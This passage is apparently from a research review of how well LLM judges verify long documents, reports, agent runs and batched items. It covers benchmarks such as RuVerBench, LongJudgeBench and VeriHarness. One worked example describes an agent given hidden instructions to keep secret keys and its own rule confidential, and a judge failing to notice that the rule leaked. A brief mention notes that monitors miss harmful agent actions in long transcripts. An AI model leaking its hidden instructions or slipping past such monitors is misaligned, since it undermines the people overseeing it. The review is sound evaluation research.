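Splitting made DeepSeek-v3 reject nearly everything, even with the second check. A summary of 1,500 Chinese characters would make twenty pieces. If mistakes on the pieces were independent, a checker that accepted 8% of faithful summaries of that length would have a false-alarm rate of roughly 12% per piece, and one that accepted 68% would have a rate of roughly 2%. A seemingly minor difference in the per-piece rate therefore determines whether the method works. DeepSeek-v3 also improved steadily as the pieces got larger, as expected with fewer verdicts to combine.

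GPT-5.2-chat gained little from splitting, perhaps partly because the matched sections were still very long. For the 100,000-token novels, the input averaged about 59,000 tokens per call, so splitting required many more decisions without making each one much easier. Shorter sections would reduce the input further but leave out more of the story.

Some errors can't be found by reading any single piece of the source. In one novel, a first-person narrator kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. The summary wrongly says that the one who knelt was Su Qin, a character who appears only in a later chapter. The grave scene doesn't name the narrator and Su Qin's chapter doesn't mention the grave, so a verifier has to connect the two to see that these are different people. Errors in the order of events, which were already the hardest kind for GPT-5.2-chat to find, also require connecting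 separate passages. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that checking in pieces fails when evidence is spread over several sections, although they didn't compare their classifier with a system that splits the text.

### Letting the judge search

A verifier that can search the source can look up the passages that bear on a claim instead of judging every piece, and search again if reading them raises a new question. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a judge to work this way. Their benchmark has more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The examples are labeled for violations of six principles, including factual consistency, sound logic and support from the source.

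Leading LLM judges had trouble finding subtle reasoning errors in these long inputs. Judge-R1, the trained judge, did better across all the fields and principles than judges that had to answer in a single turn. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from searching and how much from training.

In principle, searching should avoid some of the problems caused by splitting the document. If each passage has a 3% chance of triggering a false alarm, a judge that reads three relevant passages instead of twenty mostly irrelevant ones has about a 9% chance of raising at least one, instead of 46%. The judge can also combine passages from distant chapters, provided it searches for both. For the summary about Su Qin, it would have to find the grave scene and then check who is narrating it.

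Invented claims are still difficult to check by search, because finding no support could mean that the claim is false or that the source uses different words from the query. A judge will reject some true claims if it rejects every claim it can't find, and will accept invented ones if it lets those claims pass. Reading the whole text doesn't depend on choosing the right query, so it may still be worth the extra computation for these claims, provided the model can use a text that long.

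## Can verifiers check long reports and agent runs?

The best general models check single, clearly worded requirements against long reports about as accurately as human annotators, and they come close on the records of coding agents. They agree with experts much less often when judging the quality of a whole report. For both reports and agent runs, the long text is the output being checked, and the evidence for a verdict may be spread across dozens of sections or tool calls. Sometimes the only evidence is that a required step is missing.

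### One requirement at a time

The most direct test is RuVerBench, the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 items has one output, one rubric and a human label for whether the output meets the rubric. The outputs in 1,615 items are AI-written research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The outputs in the other 843 are coding-agent trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens and run up to 180 turns.

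In a condensed example from the paper, an agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. Under the rubric, the judge must decide whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly answers yes because the agent protected the key, even though the agent revealed the rule.

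Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team then rechecked the evidence for the rest. It had already removed about 6% of the original rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Judges would probably do somewhat worse on unscreened rubrics.

The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of rubric in each domain, for seven of the 18 models tested.

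| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The human average for coding runs combines a score of 94.8% for the hired annotators with 86.2% for the team's internal group. GPT-5.4 scored above the internal group but well below the hired annotators. The comparison slightly favours people, because when both groups made the same mistake, their answer became the official label and a judge that got the item right lost credit.

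A score of 89.4% still means many false alarms when most rubrics are met. Only 145 of the 843 coding items (17%) are violations. If GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on met and violated rubrics, about 36% of the violations it reported would be mistaken.

### Why coding runs are harder

Nearly every judge did worse on coding runs than on reports. The runs are seven times as long, which may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't show how much length matters because the two domains also differ in other ways. The research rubrics cover format, numbers, logic and facts, while the coding rubrics cover whether the agent completed the task, kept track of its plan, used its tools properly and followed the project's rules. A run also contains failed attempts and later repairs, so a judge has to work out what state the files were in at each point. Different models produced the outputs in the two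 domains, and the judges received different prompts.

The human annotators also scored four points lower on coding runs, so some of those items are probably harder to decide or have less reliable labels. The small models lost much more than people did. Qwen3.5-9B nearly matched the leaders on reports but dropped 16.5 points on coding runs, while GPT-5.4 dropped only two.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add irrelevant activity to a run while keeping the rubric and relevant events fixed, much as the padding experiments did with source documents. Other evidence suggests that length matters, since frontier models that classify agents' transcripts miss harmful actions more often in longer ones.

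### Accepting half the evidence, or demanding too much

The RuVerBench team read the judges' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In the first, which they call partial satisfaction, the judge treats some of the evidence as if it were all of it. One rubric required a report to stay within 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted the report because it stated the right time frame, but missed older evidence used later in the report. In another case, a rule required the agent to read any file before editing it. Gemini accepted an edit to a file that the agent had just created but not read.

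In the second kind of error, requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition that the rubric doesn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described how GitHub can filter out suggestions matching public code, because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

A model's strictness as a judge can change with the domain. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding runs and strict on reports.

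The strongest models also made mostly different mistakes. When the team compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in pairs, the models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs. If overlap means the share of items both models got wrong, out of those at least one got wrong, then two judges with error rates of 10% would both be wrong on about 3% of items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

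That is useful even though the errors aren't independent. The two judges in this example would disagree on about 14% of items. If a person reviewed those items and always decided correctly, the overall error rate would fall from 10% to about 3%. The remaining errors are those both judges make, which comparing their verdicts would not reveal.

### Several rubrics per call

An agent's run may have to meet many rubrics, and checking each one separately means sending the whole run to the judge every time. For an average coding run, five separate checks take about 247,000 input tokens, while one call with all five rubrics takes about 49,000. The team tested this batching on a fixed subset containing a fifth of the benchmark.

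On research reports, putting two to four rubrics in a call changed scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points, with no clear pattern. The losses were much larger on coding runs. Every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five rubrics. The table shows the change in percentage points for five of the six models.

| Judge, coding runs | 2 rubrics | 3 rubrics | 4 rubrics | 5 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
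| GLM-5.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −9.5 | +6.6 | −15.4 | −21.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |

A loss of 30 points would leave most of these judges close to guessing. But the individual numbers are noisy. A fifth of the coding items is about 169, and if violations are spread evenly, the smallest category would contain only about three violations. Missing one more of these would lower the overall score by about four points. This noise may explain why GPT-OSS-120B seems to improve with three rubrics and why Kimi K2.6 does better with five than with four. It doesn't explain why all the models lost so much at the larger sizes.

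The team's explanation, which they didn't test directly, is that a batched judge has to make several decisions over the same long text, with the evidence for each in different places. If a provider can store and reuse a run's processed text, separate calls become much cheaper, which weakens the case for batching rubrics on long runs.

### Several votes per rubric

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped a little. On coding runs, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0, but Seed 2.0 Pro's by only 0.3. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. On reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points with up to nine votes.

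As with repeated checks of a proof, a majority vote corrects occasional slips but reinforces errors that the judge makes most of the time. On coding runs, for example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. It was usually wrong on 19.8% of the items, and its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. On the other items, its accuracy was soon close to 100%, so more votes could add little.

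Changing the prompt had larger effects than voting. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points on coding runs and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs retesting before use with another.

### Judging a whole report

Judges do much worse when assessing the quality of a long text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which compares LLM judges with human experts on 1,944 items whose outputs average 9,250 tokens. In most tasks, the judge scores, compares or ranks texts, and the benchmark measures how often its preference between two texts matches the experts'. In one task, the judge decides whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning is correct.

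They tested eight judges, counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two, and gave them different kinds of help. Qwen3-Max did best when given reference material, such as an expert-written report or the correct answer, averaging 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and help exceeded 60%. The table shows the eight judges' average accuracy on each task.

| Task | No help | Written criteria | Reference material |
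|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports with original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Correctness of a final answer | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
| Medical reviews, depth of insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |

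Written criteria helped judges most on plain research reports but made them worse at judging the content of surveys and medical reviews. Reference material raised average performance the most, but about three quarters of that gain came from checking final answers, where the reference is the answer key and the judge only has to compare two answers. Giving judges both criteria and a reference was slightly worse on average than giving them the reference alone.

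Chen and colleagues compare these scores with the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. That baseline is only approximate, because a judge is also marked wrong if it refuses, runs out of context, or gives two reports the same score when the experts did not. Some of the scores below 50% may come from these ties and failures, but others come from real disagreement with the experts. For example, when GPT-5.2 ranked the content of surveys with written criteria, its ranking had a correlation of −0.34 with the experts' ranking.

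RuVerBench and LongJudgeBench both tested Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model scored 90% to 92% on single rubrics about research reports in RuVerBench, but only 71% to 72% when comparing plain research reports using written criteria in LongJudgeBench. The reports in LongJudgeBench are somewhat longer, but the bigger difference is probably the kind of question. Whether a table includes a given column has a definite answer, while experts can disagree about which report has more insight. In the study that supplied the plain research reports, agreement between experts was only 68.4%. That study may not have used the same measure as Chen and colleagues, but its result suggests that the judges' 70.8% is close to what one expert would achieve.

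Longer texts weren't always harder to judge in LongJudgeBench. Chen and colleagues sorted each set of texts into four groups by length and compared four strong judges. Accuracy tended to fall with length on the surveys, the reports with original layout and the final answers. On the plain reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall with length on creative writing, and it showed no consistent pattern on medical reviews.

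A judge can also miss that a long, orderly report doesn't answer the question. In one case, a user wanted to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered a lot of general material, but it spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that checked the report against a list of topics would find most of them there.

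Many judges also changed their preference when the same two texts appeared in the opposite order. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini changed its preference on 78.7% of pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 62.0% and Kimi K2.6 on 10.6%. A judge choosing at random would do so on about half of the pairs, so the first two were often choosing by position.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Kimi K2.6 still matched the experts on only 55.9% of creative-writing comparisons. But swapping the order of the two texts can help identify which verdicts are more reliable. If ties and failures were rare, DeepSeek V4 Flash must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, compared with 58.4% overall.

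### Local errors and whole-text errors

A verifier can spot an unclosed bracket in a few lines of code, but it may have to read a whole report to notice that the conclusion contradicts an early table. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes this difference mathematically. A "dependency kernel" measures how strongly the tokens at positions *t* and *t*′ in an output depend on each other:

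K(*t*, *t*′) = I(*y*t ; *y*t′ | all other tokens, prompt)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one token reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose everything else in a report leaves "rose" and "fell" equally likely in its last sentence, but a minus sign in the first table determines which word appears. Learning that sign provides one bit of information about the last sentence, however many pages separate them.

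Most strong dependencies in code are local, such as matching brackets and consistent types, though some extend to functions and imported files further away. In a poem or story, strong dependencies run through the whole text, so a word may fit its line and still be wrong because of how the poem ends.

Majumdar considers a verifier that reads a text while the generator is still writing it and repairs any error it finds. For an output of *L* tokens, the theory gives an upper limit:

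probability of an acceptable output ≤ γ(*L*) × e^(−ε*L*)

Here ε is the minimum chance that each token introduces a new error serious enough to spoil the output. The factor γ(*L*) is at most 1 and shrinks when earlier errors lead to later ones. If ε is one in 100,000 and earlier errors never lead to later ones, the limit is 93% for a report of 7,100 tokens and 61% for a run of 49,400 tokens.

Verification keeps γ(*L*) closer to 1 by removing errors before they spread. This works well when dependencies are local, because an error becomes detectable soon after the generator makes it. When correctness depends on text that the generator hasn't written yet, no reader can recognise the error from the unfinished text. Majumdar uses this to explain why checking during generation helps with code and database queries but does little for creative writing.

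The argument assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes, and it shows only that the upper limit on quality rises, not that quality itself improves. The accompanying measurements cover only 32 token positions, far fewer than in any report or agent run. A judge of a finished report also has an advantage over the verifier in the theory because it has the whole text. But it still has to find and connect distant parts of that text, which makes these errors harder to catch.

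The RuVerBench results fit this account loosely. On research reports, 16 of the 18 judges did better on format rubrics than on logic rubrics, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. But the categories differ in other ways, and some format rubrics require checking every citation in a report. Agent runs are also less local than the code they contain. Checking the rule about reading a file before editing it requires comparing two tool calls that may be many thousands of tokens apart.

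### Comparing attempts and testing their claims

Breaking a long output into claims and testing each against evidence outside the text can make it easier to check. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this with the same model that wrote the output. The verifier works from ten attempts at the same task, the files the task is about, and tools to search those files and run code, but it has no answer key or grading criteria.

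The verifier uses the comparison of attempts to decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims in attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. Where the ten attempts disagreed, at least one had the right answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Where all ten agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time. A majority vote would discard many correct answers and could never correct an error that all the attempts shared.

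In the paper's worked example, the task is to report a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, a third gives 120 million dollars, and the system proceeds as follows:

1. A "disagreement resolver" looks for claims on which the attempts differ and chooses a check that would separate them. Here it inspects the version history and finds that the 100 million came from a draft that the final report replaced. The evidence supports 120 million.
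2. A "consensus challenger" works separately on claims that all the attempts share, and looks for requirements they all overlooked. It checks the source file's metadata and finds that the currency is euros, although every attempt wrote dollars.
3. The same model, starting afresh without either investigator's conversation, reads both records of evidence. It picks the attempt with the fewest serious defects and lists the changes that the evidence supports.
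4. The model makes those changes and delivers the report, now with revenue of 120 million euros, together with a record of the checks. Claims that the evidence couldn't settle stay marked as unsettled.

None of the three attempts contained the correct answer, so choosing the best one would not have been enough.

A model can find errors it has just made because it now has information that it lacked while writing. A second attempt can show that a figure is in doubt, and the verifier can then check only that figure. Zhang and colleagues also gave the verifier 18 "skills", which are short written guides, some with scripts, to reading files as evidence, settling disagreements and finding the mistakes that attempts tend to share.

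The table shows average scores on five sets of long office and coding tasks, with the same model as generator and verifier.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the same tools but no set procedure or skills | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
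| Best attempt, chosen with the official grades | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full system gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. The largest gain on any one set was on APEX-Agents, where Claude's score rose from 35.8 to 47.5. But when VeriHarness only chose among attempts, it achieved less than a third of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

Language models graded several of these task sets, including one graded by Claude Opus 4.8 itself, so some of the gain could come from biases the grader shares with the system. But such biases can't explain all of it. On the spreadsheet tasks, the grader recalculates each workbook and compares it with a reference cell by cell, and the system still gained 4.9 points with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude.

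The skills are another reason for caution, because people wrote them partly from failures on development tasks, and some explain how graders treat a given kind of file. Without skills, the gains shrink to 4.1 and 4.2 points, which is probably a fairer estimate for a new kind of work.

With Claude, the resolver investigation alone raised the average to 54.3, the challenger investigation alone raised it to 52.6, and the two together raised it to 56.1. Running both in one shared context lowered the score by 0.8 points. RuVerBench found a much larger loss from batching rubrics on coding runs, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

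Choosing one of the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and revising it roughly tripled the cost. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts. The system suits a financial model or a legal memo better than a reply someone is waiting for.

VeriHarness still struggles with errors that all attempts share. On APEX-Agents, when Claude's attempts all gave the same answer, choosing with VeriHarness scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it let through, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed the mistake in a later step.

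Zhang and colleagues also let Claude write its own skills after reading its failures on development tasks and the grader's comments on them. Claude started with an empty library, and the skills it wrote raised scores on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on spreadsheets. In separate runs on the two sets, Claude wrote the same instruction not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the answer in every attempt.

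## Does checking many items at once change the verdicts?

Checking many items in one call can change the verdicts on individual items even when average accuracy barely moves. When researchers moved items to a different random batch, open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 22% of their decisions on two ambiguous tasks. On an easy task, the smaller models changed 3% to 4%. Whether frontier models do the same is mostly unknown, because studies of them have measured overall accuracy instead of changes in individual verdicts.

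### What workload means for a model

A language model's parameters stay the same between calls and it reads only the text in the current call, so its ten-thousandth separate check starts from the same point as its first. It doesn't get tired like a teacher who marks 200 essays in a day and may read the last one less carefully than the first.

A busy server can change a small share of verdicts. Servers process many prompts together, and the grouping affects how the hardware rounds numbers, which can change a close decision in either direction. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran the same prompts in groups and one at a time on two ambiguous tasks, and 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions differed.

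Workload has a stronger effect through what shares a call and how much computation each item gets. If 25 items share a call, the text of one can influence the verdict on another. A limit on output length also leaves less room to reason about each item as the batch grows. An agent that checks items one after another in a single conversation has the same problem, because the earlier items and verdicts stay in its context. (An organisation with more output than it can afford to check is overloaded in a different sense.)

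Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use "fatigue" to mean a language model's decline within one long response. They track three signals as the model writes: how much attention it gives the original prompt, how far its hidden state has moved since the end of the prompt, and whether its uncertainty about the next token has left a normal range. A weighted sum of the three gives a "Fatigue Index" between 0 and 1. In nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index correlated closely with repetitive text (0.94), and it rose sooner when the context was longer.

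These experiments measure long generation, not checking, and the index restarts with each response. The results might apply to a verifier that writes hundreds of verdicts or a very long critique in one response, but they give no reason to expect a verifier to get worse over a thousand separate calls.

### One answer in three batches

Xie and Alanwar call a grader "separable" if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt, their order, or the item's position among them. The design of an ordinary language model doesn't guarantee this. When a model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already read all 25 and written eleven verdicts, and any of that text can affect the twelfth.

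In one of their examples, a science question asks how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The reference answer is that the optimum lies within the range. A student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," and a human marked this as correct. Qwen3-4B graded the same answer several times:

| How the model saw the answer | Verdict | Probability of that verdict |
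|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | 0.97 |
| In random batch A | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| In batch A, with the instruction reworded | Partially correct | 1.00 |
| In random batch B | Partially correct | 0.85 |
| In random batch C | Correct | 1.00 |

Each verdict looks confident, so nobody who saw only one of them would suspect that it depended on the other 24 answers.

Suppose an item has a probability *p* of being accepted in a random batch. Two independent random batches disagree about it if the first accepts and the second rejects, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. Therefore

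probability of a changed decision = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The two batches disagree 18% of the time if *p* is 0.9, half of the time if *p* is 0.5, and never if *p* is 0 or 1. The average of these rates over all items is the share of decisions that a new random arrangement changes. A share of 18% could mean that every item has a *p* of 0.9, or that 36% of items have a *p* of 0.5 and the rest never change.

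### How often decisions change

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, a model rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and comments rated at the level of personal insults or higher counted as harmful. In the grading task, which is the closest of the three to a verifier's usual work, it judged whether students' short answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. In the third task, it predicted from a review's text whether the customer had given at least four out of five stars.

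Each model graded every item alone and in three random arrangements of 80 batches of 25. Even trivial changes to a prompt alter some verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar also renamed the item labels and reworded the instruction while keeping the batches the same. The table gives the range across five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and four with 14 to 32 billion.

| Task | Models | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Largest change from renaming, rewording or rounding |
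|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4–9B | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Grading | 4–9B | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Stars | 4–9B | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |
| Harm | 14–32B | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Grading | 14–32B | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |

The rate is low for star ratings because most reviews are clear. A new batch changed the exact star rating for 16% to 21% of reviews, but the old and new ratings were usually on the same side of the threshold, such as four and five.

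Smaller batches helped only modestly. With five items per prompt, the small models' verdicts differed from those they gave on the same items alone in 9% to 16% of cases, compared with 12% to 23% for batches of fifty. Checking the model's confidence is only a partial safeguard. Verdicts changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time for items a model had graded alone with low confidence, and 6% to 21% of the time for those it had graded with high confidence.

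### Why average accuracy hides the changes

On harm and grading, checking items in batches instead of singly changed the small models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Most teams would accept a loss of that size in return for a large saving. AUROC stays stable because a new batch raises the scores of some items and lowers those of others, so the overall ranking is about as good as before.

Plain accuracy has the same weakness. If *e*A and *e*B are the error rates in two arrangements and *e*AB is the share of items that are wrong in both, then for an accept-or-reject decision

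share of decisions changed = *e*A + *e*B − 2*e*AB

Suppose a model has a 20% error rate whether it checks items one at a time or in batches. If it gets the same items wrong both ways, no verdicts change. If it gets entirely different items wrong, 40% of verdicts change, even though accuracy is still 80%. A student whose correct answer is marked wrong because of the batch it was in does not benefit from the model correcting someone else's grade.

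Batching can also make a verifier more lenient without lowering its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold. The small version of Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A moderation team that validated the batched system on AUROC would approve it and then find that it flagged over a third fewer comments.

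Small shifts in score change a surprising number of decisions. If a new batch moves scores by about one point on a hundred-point scale, only items within about a point of the threshold can change sides. If it moves them by two points, about twice as many items are close enough. The number of changed decisions therefore grows with the size of the shift, while the variance of the scores grows with its square. Xie and Alanwar work this out for scores that follow a bell curve with the threshold in the middle:

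share of decisions changed = arccos(1 − *D*) / π

*D* is the share of the scores' total variance that comes from the batch. A *D* of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a *D* of 10% changes 14.4%. The loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to *D*, so it can be too small to notice even when many decisions change. Xie and Alanwar estimate *D* at 6% to 24% for harm and grading, and at less than 1% for star ratings.

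### Voting over reordered batches

One remedy is to grade the same batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the five small models, comparing majority verdicts between two sets of batches in which each item had different neighbours. Three votes left 71% to 76% of the original disagreements, five left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60% but took nine times the computation. In the worst case, Granite on the grading task, disagreement fell from 21.9% of items to 12.4%.

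Voting across several orderings of a batch can average out the effects of an item's position and the order of its neighbours, which accounted for most of the variation between batches. But 11% to 22% of the variation came from which neighbours the item had, and reordering the batch doesn't change those.

The rest of the problem is that changed decisions fall roughly with the square root of the variance in scores. Averaging nine independent scores therefore cuts the variance to a ninth but the changed decisions only to about a third. A majority vote removes fewer changed decisions than an average because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Xie and Alanwar calculate that nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the disagreements even if it made no difference which neighbours an item had.

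Taking a majority vote over different batches also changes which items are graded together, but it doesn't restore the verdicts that items get when graded alone. Verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions, and the majority vote over fifteen random batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Batching therefore shifts many verdicts in a consistent direction as well as adding noise.

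The verdict on an item graded alone can be wrong. For four of the ten combinations of model and task, when that verdict disagreed with the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more often. The main reason to grade items separately is that the result doesn't depend on which other items happen to be in the batch. These experiments give much weaker support for the claim that separate grading is more accurate.

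### How neighbours influence a verdict

A neighbouring item could influence a verdict through its text or through the verdict the model has already written about it. To separate these two effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, replaced part of what it had read or written, and recorded the probabilities for its next token. They did this for 200 items per task, placing each once in the middle of a batch and once at the end.

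On harm and grading, they found the following effects:

| What they replaced | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts, with those from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts, with those from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts, each lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts, with the ones the same neighbours got alone | 2–12% |

Both routes matter about equally. Replacing both had less effect than the two separate effects combined, perhaps because a model becomes less certain when it reads texts with verdicts that don't match them. The large effect of lowering the earlier verdicts shows that the model responds to what those verdicts are, not just to their presence.

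The first item in a batch gives further evidence. When the model judges this item, it has read all the texts but hasn't yet written any verdicts. Reordering the neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions for first items, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% for items in the other positions tested.

This suggests that mistakes can spread from one verdict to the next. If a model judges an early answer too harshly, that verdict becomes part of the text it uses to judge the next answer. Asking for every verdict in one list therefore adds a source of error that separate calls don't have, even if the model reads each answer carefully.

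### Several criteria for one answer

A batch can also contain several requirements for the same output. RuVerBench found large losses when judges checked four or five rubrics at once on long coding runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared giving a judge one criterion per call with giving it all of an answer's criteria together, using answers to medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models voted on each criterion to supply the correct verdicts.

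Accuracy was lower with batching in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more permissive, accepting more answers that met a criterion but also more that didn't. This shift was larger for criteria at the beginning and middle of the list than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

The team then used the judges' verdicts as rewards for training two small generators and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results on four sets of questions. Training on batched verdicts gave a higher average score in only six of 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small. Averaged over the four sets, the two generators trained with the small judge scored 1.5 and 0.9 points lower on a hundred-point scale when the judge worked in batches. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, batching lowered one generator's score by 0.8 points and left the other's unchanged.

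The team trained the generators with GRPO, which probably explains why a more lenient judge did so little damage. GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers, so nothing changes if the judge is equally lenient with all of them. Batching does some harm because it makes more of the rewards in a group identical, which leaves the generator less to learn from. When a verifier decides whether to release an answer, though, every extra false acceptance lets through a wrong answer.

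*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about whether answers follow instructions, also reports that judging a whole checklist in one pass is cheaper but less accurate than making one call per rubric. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, Gemini 3 Flash checks each output against 15 criteria in 15 separate calls. Each call includes only one criterion, so the model can't let a success on one make up for a failure on another.

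Checking things separately doesn't always help, however. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare pairs of short answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Using a separate call for each criterion made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts. When they also had to give reasons, separate calls lowered every judge's agreement with human preferences.

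The answers in that study were only a few hundred words long, so the judges didn't have to find evidence scattered across a long input, as they do when checking a coding run. Writing about relevance and truthfulness may also have helped them assess overall quality. Either way, the results don't support a general rule that every criterion needs its own model call.

### The case for batching

The best evidence in favour of batching comes from social science, where researchers use language models to sort large numbers of texts. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained research assistants had already labelled. They varied the number of tweets per call from 1 to 1,000.

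Six of the eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their one-tweet-per-call accuracy when given 100 tweets per call, and token costs were over 80% lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because they often failed to return a usable list of answers.

Pipal and colleagues also varied the number of questions about each tweet while keeping 25 tweets in the call. With up to ten questions at once, every model except GPT-5-nano lost at most 2.2 points. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5.

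To find out whether the longer prompt's length caused these losses, the researchers padded a four-question prompt with background text to the same length. All the models did as well on it as on the ordinary four-question prompt. At this scale, the number of questions hurt accuracy, and the extra tokens made no visible difference.

These findings are compatible with Xie and Alanwar's. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order, so they couldn't see whether a tweet's label would change if the tweets around it did. Many labels can change while accuracy falls by less than 2 points, as the error formula shows. Their models were mostly newer and probably stronger than the small open ones, and their prompts included worked examples, so the labels may actually have been more stable.

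Pipal and colleagues argue that the error added by batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21%. This argument works well for a study that estimates how many tweets support a policy, because many individual errors cancel out. It is less persuasive for a verifier that decides whether a particular answer passes. Even an estimate of a total can be wrong if batching shifts the threshold, as it did for Gemma-4.

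### One item per call with a cached prefix

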